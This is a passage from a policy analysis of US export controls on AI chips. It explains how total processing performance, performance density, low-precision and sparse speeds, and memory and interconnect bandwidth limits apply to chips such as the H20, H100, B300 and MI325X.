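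The foundry can rely on a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized". A statement that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors is also enough if the foundry or an approved company packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, so a result below the limit is safe. BIS allows a more careful count from the design files in borderline cases.

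Transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP that the foundry can work out without trusting the customer, but large chips for other purposes also fall under the presumption until an acceptable designer vouches for them. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries could initially qualify as authorized without applying for approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) moved their deadline for applying from April to 31 December 2026. In November, it narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, which ways are affected depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

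### Several dies in one package

Many AI chips consist of several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, in a single package. Adding up the dies can make a chip's rating several times higher than rating one die alone. The package is the natural unit to rate, because the formula covers all processing units "on the integrated circuit" and the control list's examples of integrated circuits include multichip ones. The definition of performance density also refers to "logic dies" in the plural.

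AMD's MI325X, for example, has eight computing dies and a dense 16-bit speed of 1,307.4 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,920 for the whole package. A single die would rate about 2,615, little more than half the 4,800 limit. In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review and named the MI325X as an example of a chip below it. That limit is just above the package's total, so it makes sense only if the exporter adds up the dies.

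The same example suggests that BIS intends exporters to count only a chip's matrix circuits, which is the usual practice. The notes do not define a "processing unit", and AI chips also have general-purpose arithmetic circuits. The MI325X's general-purpose circuits perform 163.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Counting them would add about 5,230 and bring the chip's total to about 26,150, well over the limit that BIS evidently thought it met. In 2022 the notes had called for the maximum "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously", which suggested counting both kinds of circuit, but BIS removed that phrase in 2023.

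### Processors joined to accelerators

Some packages contain an ordinary processor as well as an AI accelerator. AMD's MI300A, for instance, combines 24 processor cores with six accelerator dies. The accelerator dies have a combined total processing performance of about 15,690. The processor cores would add about 90, or 0.6%, by a rough calculation from their clock speed and arithmetic units, so including them makes no practical difference for this chip.

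It could make a difference for a chip near the limit whose parts are fastest in different formats. Take a hypothetical chip with two units:

| | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Unit B | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,500 |

If the exporter has to use one format for the whole chip, the highest total is 4,000. If the exporter uses each unit's best format and adds the results, the total is 5,000, which exceeds the threshold. The notes partly support both methods. They require the exporter to add up a TPP for each processing unit, but the instruction to use the highest value refers to the formats of the chip as a whole. A sentence in the notes could settle which method applies.

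When the processor and the accelerator are in separate packages, exporters rate them separately, even if they share a circuit board. NVIDIA's GB200, for example, has one processor and two AI chips on a board. Each AI chip is far above the 4,800 threshold by itself, so the board is controlled regardless of their combined rating.

### Boards and computers

Entry 4A090 covers computers, boards and components that contain a controlled chip. A single chip over the limit is enough to bring a product under the entry, and exporters do not add up the ratings of several smaller chips. A server with one A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, is therefore covered. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than that of an H100, but TPP alone does not bring a server containing them under the entry. BIS added performance density to the chip entry partly because buyers could otherwise combine many smaller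 data-center chips to match a restricted one.

A commenter objected that a civilian product should not need a licence just because it contained one controlled chip, unless somebody had put the chip there to evade the rules. BIS disagreed, arguing that exporters could otherwise get around the chip controls by building the chips into larger products. It added that the approach was not new, because exporters already have to look at the processor inside a computer to calculate the computer's APP.

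BIS applies 4A090 only to general-purpose computers. It told a commenter that it does not treat network security appliances or DNA sequencing machines as computers under 4A090, and it also did not intend the entry to cover routers and switches. An exporter of such equipment first has to decide what kind of product it is, regardless of the chip inside, and that classification can matter more than the chip's rating.

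Computers still have an APP limit too, and a commenter asked which of the two ratings applied to exports to China. BIS replied that TPP measures the performance of a single chip, while APP measures the combined performance of several. A computer can exceed both limits. To make such cases easier to classify, BIS added a paragraph labelled ".z" to nine other entries in the control list. A computer that falls under the older APP entry but contains an AI chip above the 3A090 limits now has its own label.

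### Reach beyond the United States

Foreign chipmakers often have to calculate TPP too, because BIS's foreign direct product rules can apply US export controls to chips made abroad using certain US technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster reports that the version for advanced chips still applied to destinations worldwide after the November 2026 rule. That rule also uses the total TPP of a data center's chips to determine when remote customers from China trigger a licence requirement.

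BIS also wanted other governments to adopt the controls. A commenter asked it to give 3A090 a number from the series for purely American controls. BIS refused because it planned to submit the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the United States had done with APP. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on a control aimed at China's military would be much harder to get.

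## Counting low-precision and sparse arithmetic

The A100 has the same total processing performance (TPP) at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but NVIDIA's 2025 chip, the B300, has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. Regulators therefore have to decide whether 4-bit arithmetic is useful enough to count. They also have to deal with sparse speeds, which can double a chip's TPP if an exporter uses them by mistake.

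### 4-bit numbers and block scaling

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. The 4-bit floating-point format on NVIDIA's recent chips can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same numbers with a minus sign. The numbers inside a neural network vary far more widely, from tiny fractions to large outliers.

Block scaling makes coarse number formats usable. The chip stores one scale factor for each group of neighbouring numbers and multiplies the whole group by it. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, uses an 8-bit scale factor for each block of 16 numbers and a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

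Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. With a scale factor of 2, the chip can store it as 6. A value of 0.3 in the same block becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero. If the largest number were 0.6, the scale factor would be 0.1 and the chip could store the 0.3 exactly, as 3. One large number thus reduces the precision of the others in its block, and small blocks limit how many numbers are affected.

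An 8-bit scale factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so an NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits. This agrees with NVIDIA's statement that the format needs about 1.8 times less memory than 8-bit numbers. The TPP notes, which BIS wrote before NVIDIA sold chips with this format, do not mention scale factors, and the natural reading is that the bit length is 4. Counting the scale factor's share would raise the B300's rating to 67,500.

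### The B200, the B300 and Rubin

NVIDIA lists the B300 at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit ones:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

5,000 × 8 = 40,000

The next table does the same for the H100, the B200 (the B300's predecessor), and Rubin, which NVIDIA had in full production in late 2026. A chip's TPP is the highest figure in its row.

| Chip | 16-bit speed × 16 | 8-bit speed × 8 | 4-bit speed × 4 |
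|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | about 15,800 | no 4-bit floating-point mode |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The figures for the B200 and B300 are for their fastest versions. NVIDIA lists the DGX B300, a server with eight chips, at 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip. Each chip in that server has a rating of 54,000 based on its 4-bit speed and about 36,000 based on its 8-bit speed.

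On the B200, halving the bit length still doubles the speed. The B300 breaks this pattern because NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores to favour 4-bit arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), the redesign slowed other formats, including 8-bit integers. 8-bit integer speed fell from 5,000 trillion operations per second to about 165 trillion, although 8-bit floating-point speed stayed the same.

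Rubin departs from the pattern because its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 3.5 times the B200's, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times as high. NVIDIA projects that training a very large model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200-generation chips. If that is right, 16-bit speed badly understates the improvement, though Rubin's faster memory and networking must account for some of it.

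All four chips far exceed the 4,800 limit in any format, so the choice of format doesn't affect whether they need a licence. It does matter for rules that add up the TPP of many chips, and for weaker versions that a maker designs to fit under a limit.

### Can 4-bit arithmetic train a model?

NVIDIA says that when running a finished model, NVFP4's accuracy is within about 1% of 8-bit arithmetic in many cases. Training at low precision is harder because it makes many small corrections to the model's parameters, and rounding errors that are mostly in one direction can accumulate. For instance, if a correction of 0.15 always rounds to zero, it is never applied.

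One remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds up or down at random. It would round 0.15 to 0.5 in 30% of cases and to zero in the rest, so the average would still be 0.15. Training recipes also mix the numbers in a block before rounding, to spread out large values, and keep some layers of the model in a longer format.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a team at NVIDIA used such a recipe to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed close to that of the same model trained in 8-bit arithmetic, with a small gap late in training. The two models' scores on test questions matched. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the final stage narrowed the gap in loss.

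In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, 16-bit training. They trained two models on a trillion tokens each, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with about 32 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. With the best 4-bit recipe, the final loss was just under 1.2% above the baseline for the smaller model and about 0.8% above it for the larger one. Repeating a run changed the training loss by at most 0.06%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

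Those runs kept the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit arithmetic throughout. When Agrusa and colleagues ran every layer of the smaller model in 4-bit arithmetic, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, which short experiments would not have shown. Weaker recipes also often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

It is hard to say how much a 1% gap in loss matters. Agrusa and colleagues compared the test scores of two 4-bit recipes with each other, not with those of a 16-bit model. The models are also small by current standards. The 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is about 1/140 of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order. Still, both papers suggest that a medium-sized model can be trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic with a small drop in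 quality.

The remaining 16-bit work takes up a lot of the time, however. Suppose that 85% of the operations run at the B300's 4-bit speed and 15% at its 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion per second. The time for a trillion operations is then:

0.85 / 15,000 + 0.15 / 2,500 ≈ 0.000117 seconds

That works out to about 8,600 trillion operations per second, or 57% of the 4-bit peak. The same calculation for the B200 gives about 6,900 trillion. On this rough estimate, which assumes that every layer needs the same amount of arithmetic, the B300 trains about 24% faster than the B200, while its TPP is 50% higher. But the B300 is also 1.7 times as fast as it would be if it did everything at 8 bits, so leaving out 4-bit speed would be a mistake too.

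### Which formats should count?

Taking the highest result over all formats, as TPP does, works best when a regulator can't know what a buyer will do with a chip. It covers both training and running models, and it covers a new format as soon as a chip supports it. But a format that speeds up only part of the work raises the whole rating. Composite theoretical performance had this problem when chipmakers added multimedia circuits to cheap processors.

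Under the highest-result rule, slowing down one format can also let a designer keep more of a chip's arithmetic units. Other limits aside, a cut-down B300 could keep just under 35% of its units and stay below the January 2026 TPP limit of 21,000 for sales to China. If NVIDIA also slowed the 4-bit mode to twice the 8-bit speed, the chip could keep about 52%. It would have the same TPP as the first cut-down version but be 50% faster at 8 and 16 bits.

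A regulator could instead choose one reference format, such as dense 16-bit floating point. That makes chips of different generations easy to compare and prevents an unusual mode from inflating the result. BIS did this for computers when it adopted adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic. BIS argued in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that counting short operations had complicated the old formula "with no offsetting benefit to national security".

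Chip designers may stop investing in the reference format, which would make ratings based on it misleading. If BIS had chosen 8-bit integers as the reference in 2022, the B200 would rate 40,000 and the B300 about 1,320, which is below every threshold in entry 3A090. A chip with Rubin's 8-bit speed but no 16-bit circuits would rate zero under a 16-bit standard.

Chips can also emulate a longer number format by making several passes with shorter numbers. NVIDIA quotes 200 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second for Rubin on this basis, while the chip's own 64-bit units perform 33 trillion. A rule with a fixed format would have to specify which figure counts.

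It seems natural for a rule about training capacity to count only the formats that developers use for training. BIS came close to this in September 2024, when it proposed a regulation to carry out the executive order's reporting duties (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal set a limit on a cluster's speed "for AI training" but did not list the formats that qualified, so these could change without any change in the text. Rubin's specifications now include a 4-bit speed for training, so an owner could hardly argue that the format is only for running models. Because the proposed limit did not weight operations by bit length, a B300 would count six times as much at 4 bits as at 16.

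If a rule counted only the number formats used in training, somebody would have to keep a list of those formats up to date, and developers don't have to disclose which ones they use. The rule would also ignore formats that are useful only for running models, so it would be a poor fit for export controls, which are meant to restrict the use of AI as well as its development.

The last option is to keep all formats but replace bit length with another weight. Composite theoretical performance gave short numbers relatively more weight than TPP does, so its formula would favour the B300's 4-bit mode even more strongly. Weighting by the square of the bit length would favour short formats less than TPP does. This has some logic, since multiplying two numbers digit by digit takes roughly four times as much circuitry when both are twice as long. The B200 and B300 would then tie, because both would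 get their highest score at 16 bits, and Rubin would score 75% higher. But a chip with only the B300's 4-bit mode would rate slightly below an H100, so a designer could greatly lower a chip's rating by removing the longer formats.

Ideally, the weight given to a 4-bit operation would reflect how much training it achieves. Agrusa and colleagues describe an earlier study, Quartet, that expresses the harm from rounding as a loss of parameters and training data. A regulator would need this kind of conversion, but the result would depend on software. Compared with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the recipe from Agrusa and colleagues cut the gap in loss by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on the other, with no change in hardware.

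For export controls, the highest result is probably the best of these choices, because overrating some chips does less harm than letting designers escape the rule by removing a format. A reporting rule can be more flexible. It could require makers to report the dense speed at 16, 8 and 4 bits, which they usually publish anyway, and leave the regulator to combine the figures.

### Sparse speeds

It is easier to decide whether to count sparse speed, because that figure includes operations the chip never performs. NVIDIA's chips use a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. The chip stores the other two numbers and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. It needs two multiply-accumulates for each group instead of four, so it finishes in half the time. NVIDIA still counts all four in its datasheets, so the advertised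 speed doubles although the arithmetic units work no faster.

To get this speed, a developer has to force the numbers into the pattern, usually by setting the smallest two in each group to zero. Zeros that follow no set pattern, which Qualcomm (2025) calls unstructured sparsity, don't help unless they happen to fit. Keeping to a fixed pattern without harming the model is especially hard during training, because the numbers change at every step. Qualcomm quotes dense speeds for its own processors and describes them as the more realistic measure for AI, but other companies quote sparse speeds.

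The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves sparse speeds out of total processing performance (TPP). In August 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the regulations, licence applicants still had to calculate TPP from the notes to entry 3A090.

The 2024 reporting proposal also specified speed "without sparsity". BIS gave no reason for this and invited comments on the proposed limits. It may have wanted to match the chip rule, and because training seldom uses sparsity, there was little reason to count it in a limit on speed for training.

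Datasheets make it easy to use the sparse speed by mistake. For the B200, NVIDIA lists 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second dense and 20,000 trillion sparse, so an exporter who uses the sparse figure gets a TPP of 80,000 instead of 40,000. NVIDIA's technical article on the B300 puts the dense speed first, but its page for the DGX B300 puts the sparse speed first. The list of key features in NVIDIA's datasheet for the same server gives "72 petaFLOPS of training performance", or 72,000 trillion operations per second, without marking the figure as sparse. Dividing that figure among eight chips and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 72,000 per chip, while the dense 8-bit speed gives 36,000.

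Mistakenly using sparse speed to calculate TPP could decide whether a chip qualifies for sale. AMD's MI325X is just under the January 2026 limit, but its sparse speed would give it a TPP of about 41,840, well over the limit.

Halving a chip's sparse speed can give the wrong dense speed. The B300's sparse 4-bit speed is 20,000 trillion operations per second, only a third above its dense speed, so halving it would give a TPP of 40,000 instead of 60,000. When NVIDIA announced the chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* listed a sparse speed of 30,000 trillion, twice the dense speed. It also estimated the 8-bit speed at half the 4-bit speed, with a question mark. This estimate was 50% too high.

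Rubin has made it harder to separate dense from sparse performance. NVIDIA lists 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. The product page labels the higher figure as sparse, but NVIDIA's technical article attributes it to "adaptive compression" in the hardware and doesn't mention a fixed pattern of zeros. If the chip can reach that speed on ordinary matrices, an exporter could reasonably ask whether the TPP should be based on the higher figure, which would make it 200,000 instead of 140,000. The notes do not define "dense" for a chip that compresses the numbers itself.

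## Adding limits on interconnect, chip density and memory

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can calculate, but not how fast it can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore suit quite different work. Since 2022, BIS has combined its speed limit with limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth, speed per square millimetre of silicon and memory bandwidth. NVIDIA responded to most of these limits with a chip for the Chinese market that fell just outside the controls.

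### Why one speed figure is not enough

A chip keeps a model's parameters in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move this way per second. If the chip fetches and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long the work takes:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

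A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 60 gigabytes. To generate one token of an answer, the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes and perform about 60 billion operations, two for each parameter. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds and the reading takes 17.9 milliseconds, so the H100 can generate at most 56 tokens per second, and its tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

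The H20, the weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China, performs only 148 trillion operations per second, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s. It can generate 67 tokens per second, 19% more than the H100, with 15% of the H100's TPP.

The result changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. The same formula gives these upper limits for the 30-billion-parameter model:

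| Simultaneous users | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 |
| 32 | 1,790 | 2,130 |
| 64 | 3,570 | 2,470 |
| 256 | 14,290 | 2,470 |
| 512 | 16,480 | 2,470 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With 512 users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast, which is the ratio of their TPPs. The table somewhat understates the H20's usefulness. A chip also has to store and reread intermediate results for every conversation, which takes up memory and bandwidth, and a single H100 would probably run out of memory before it could serve as many users as the bottom rows list.

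Training resembles the cases at the bottom of the table because each batch of training data contains thousands of tokens. The chip uses every parameter thousands of times after reading it, so peak speed matters most. TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training but a poor guide to how well it generates answers for a few users at a time.

Training also depends on the interconnect, the links between chips. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle until the results arrive.

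### The 600 GB/s test and the A800

In October 2022, a chip fell under entry 3A090 only if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 GB/s. Exporters calculated this rate by adding up the traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs. They left out memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with the volatile memory that holds a model's parameters while it runs.

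BIS probably took the number from the A100, whose twelve high-speed links carry 50 GB/s each, for a total of 600 GB/s. Fortune (2023) explains that the government targeted chips with high chip-to-chip bandwidth because they are well suited to networking in data centers and supercomputers.

The entry covered only chips that met both tests, so a chipmaker could avoid it by failing whichever test did less harm to its product. NVIDIA, with about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at stake, chose to reduce bandwidth. Its A800 was an A100 with the links cut to 400 GB/s, according to a distributor's specifications described in Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. The chip went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had published the rule. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed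 to exceed" the government's test. A limit that customers could remove with software would not have been enough, because the entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate.

NVIDIA then did the same with the H100. The H800 had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence under 3A090. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relayed a report that NVIDIA had cut the interconnect by about half, to around 300 GB/s. Those figures are inconsistent, because the H100's links carry 900 GB/s and half of that is 450 GB/s. Later specifications give 400 GB/s for the H800.

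ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* cites a CCS Insight analyst who considered the A800 a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips. A rough calculation suggests that its slower links had a smaller effect. It assumes that an A100 cluster spends 12% of its time on communication, in line with the training handbook's estimate, and that all of this communication goes over these links. Cutting their speed by a third increases communication time from 12% to 18% of the original run time, so the whole run takes 6% longer. For the H800, the same assumptions give 15%. The loss could be larger if engineers split each layer of a model finely among chips, but some of the traffic in a large cluster goes through separate network cards, which NVIDIA didn't need to slow down.

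Developers could also adapt to the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By the usual estimate, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in about two months. DeepSeek had to do a lot of engineering to overlap communication with computation, but it still trained a model close to the leading ones of its day.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view of the test. In its October 2023 rule, BIS said it had learned that chips outside the original entry could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote the entry without the bandwidth condition. The document is confusing on this point because BIS tells one commenter that it "retains this parameter". But the new entry has no transfer rate, and Baker McKenzie also reads the change as a removal, meant to counter workarounds.

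Dropping the bandwidth condition had the drawback of extending the controls to the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The 2022 entry had not covered the card because it has no high-speed links to other cards.

### Performance density

With the bandwidth test gone, a company could still have stayed under 4,800 by selling several smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore added performance density:

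performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

Dividing a chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each but leaves the density unchanged. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. BIS set its upper density limit just below that, at 5.92. A third of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so it would still be controlled as strictly as the whole chip.

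The entry has two bands. For chips that are designed or marketed for data centers, they work out as follows:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | outside | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
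| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The upper band, 3A090.a, is for the most powerful data-center chips. BIS created 3A090.b for weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters can send these chips to China under the same Notified Advanced Computing exception that covers the RTX 4090.

The entry doesn't cover any chip with a TPP below 1,600, however dense it is. This keeps small chips out, but it also means that a chip equivalent to a quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, could be sold freely. A buyer would have to link four of them to match an A100.

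The applicable die area covers only logic dies, so the memory stacks in the package don't count. The dies must also have non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Chipmakers moved to these at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. Without this condition, a designer could lower a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die with older, planar transistors to the package.

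A designer can still lower a chip's density by adding silicon made with non-planar transistors. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 500 square millimetres has a density of 4.0, which puts it in the lower band. Adding a second logic die of 130 square millimetres reduces the density to 3.17 and takes the chip outside the entry, even if the extra die contributes nothing to its speed. The definition also doesn't give a density for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable area is zero and the notes don't explain how to handle division by zero. A single chip made with such an old process could hardly reach a TPP of 1,600, so this gap is mostly theoretical.

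### The H20

NVIDIA's next set of chips for China fitted closely around the new table. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and uses the H100's die design, which measures 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

At that TPP, a chip falls into the lower band only if its density is 3.2 or more, so the H20 is narrowly outside both bands. If its TPP were 1.4% higher, it would reach 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6. At its actual TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would put its density above 3.2.

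Two other chips from the same period were just as close to the limits. According to specifications reported at the time, the L20 had a TPP of 1,912 on a die of about 609 square millimetres, giving it a density of 3.14. The smaller L2 had a much higher density, but its TPP of 1,544 was below the level at which the density limits apply.

The density limit made computing power more expensive. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which together contain about 5,400 square millimetres of advanced silicon instead of 814. For a buyer who wanted to train large models, this was a much greater disadvantage than the H800's slower links.

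The 2023 entry no longer limited interconnect speed and set no limit on memory, and NVIDIA took advantage of both in the H20. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100, and higher memory bandwidth. Its links run at the full 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's rate. BIS had restricted computing power, which training needs most, but NVIDIA could still sell China a chip with the strong memory performance needed for answering users. This mattered more as developers turned to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because these models generate all that text token by token.

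### Controls on memory

The H20 and nearly every other AI accelerator use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which several memory dies are stacked and connected to the processor over a very wide path. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that the memory built into processors is extremely fast but takes up too much room, while ordinary memory chips are cheap but too slow. HBM is a compromise between the two, though it costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard DDR5 memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*.

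BIS began to control this memory as a product in its own right in December 2024. Its reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), was that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, uses another density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

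The limit is 2 GB/s per square millimetre. One of the newest stacks, a 36-gigabyte HBM4 product from Micron, delivers more than 2,800 GB/s. To get under the limit, it would have to cover more than 1,400 square millimetres, far more than the area of an H100's die. A typical GDDR6 chip, the memory on many gaming cards, delivers about 64 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of about 0.4. Because the two kinds of memory differ so much in density, BIS could set a limit between them with little risk of restricting ordinary products.

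As with processors, dividing by area prevents a maker from avoiding the limit by selling smaller pieces. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the control also applies to some memory made abroad, and that an exception covers certain shipments to US-owned and some allied-owned companies in the restricted countries.

However, the rule did not cover the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text of the entry excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese company designing its own AI chip could no longer freely import memory stacks for it, but could still buy an H20 with the stacks already inside.

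### The April 2025 letters

The US government closed that gap by letter. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD also needed a licence for a similar chip, the MI308.

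BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it directly, without changing the control list, so the letters' thresholds did not appear in entry 3A090. Intel told its Chinese customers what they were. A chip needed a licence if it had any of the following:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for both together

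The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first figure. Its links and its connection to the host computer total about 1,030 GB/s, just under the second. A redesigned H20 that kept all these connections could have had only about 670 GB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly a sixth of the original.

A chip had to stay under all of these limits, whereas in 2022 it only had to stay under one of the two. This left less room for redesigns but did not end them. NVIDIA's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, used graphics memory instead of HBM, and press reports put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s.

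Such limits, including the one in the letters, can also quickly lose their force when policy changes. In July 2025, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20 after all.

### The limits of January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and eased licence reviews for much stronger chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence to send these chips to China or Macau, but BIS decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. A chip must be below both limits to get this easier review, while the limits in 3A090 determine which chips need a licence.

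The published figures of four well-known chips compare with the ceilings as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | no, above both |

The H100 is within the limits, although some commentary has put it above them. It has about three quarters of the permitted TPP and half of the permitted memory bandwidth. BIS describes the policy as covering the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, which include the H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is faster and larger.

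BIS did not explain how it chose the two numbers, but the memory ceiling, like the TPP ceiling, is a little above the MI325X's figure. In the calculation for the 30-billion-parameter model, a chip at the memory ceiling could generate at most 108 tokens per second for a single user. The H200 could generate 80 and the B200 133.

The memory bandwidth limit would matter most for chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory, like the H20. For example, a B300 cut down to fit under the TPP limit could keep its 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and generate text for a single user faster than an H200. That bandwidth would exceed the limit in the January 2026 rule.

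The definition of memory bandwidth is also harder to get around than earlier ones. It covers all bandwidth between the chip and its main memory, whether or not that memory is in the same package. A chip with 6,000 GB/s from stacks in its package and 600 GB/s from graphics memory on the circuit board would total 6,600 GB/s and exceed the limit. Bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other chips can count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but the exporter has to include it in one total or the other. Interconnect bandwidth has no limit, but the applicant has to report it, along with the capacity of the memory in the package and the chip's peak power consumption.

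This rule's strongest defence against redesign, however, is a non-technical requirement that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this to exclude chips designed solely for export. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so it would also fail a separate condition that ties export volume to those sales. Applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory must confirm the figures.

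Choosing the right metrics does not settle how high the ceilings should be. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which had needed a special licence nine months earlier. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is a claim about the benefits of trade that no choice of metric can settle.

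### How many limits to set

An added limit can make a rule stricter or looser, depending on whether the drafter joins the limits with "or" or "and". In 2022 a chip had to exceed both limits to be controlled, so the bandwidth limit narrowed the entry and gave designers a second way to avoid control. In the same rule, BIS joined two much lower limits in entry 3A991.p with "or" (8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s), so the second limit widened that entry. "Or" is usually the better choice for a drafter worried about redesign, but it covers more ordinary products. For example, NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so a general limit of 1,400 GB/s would cover it whatever its arithmetic speed.

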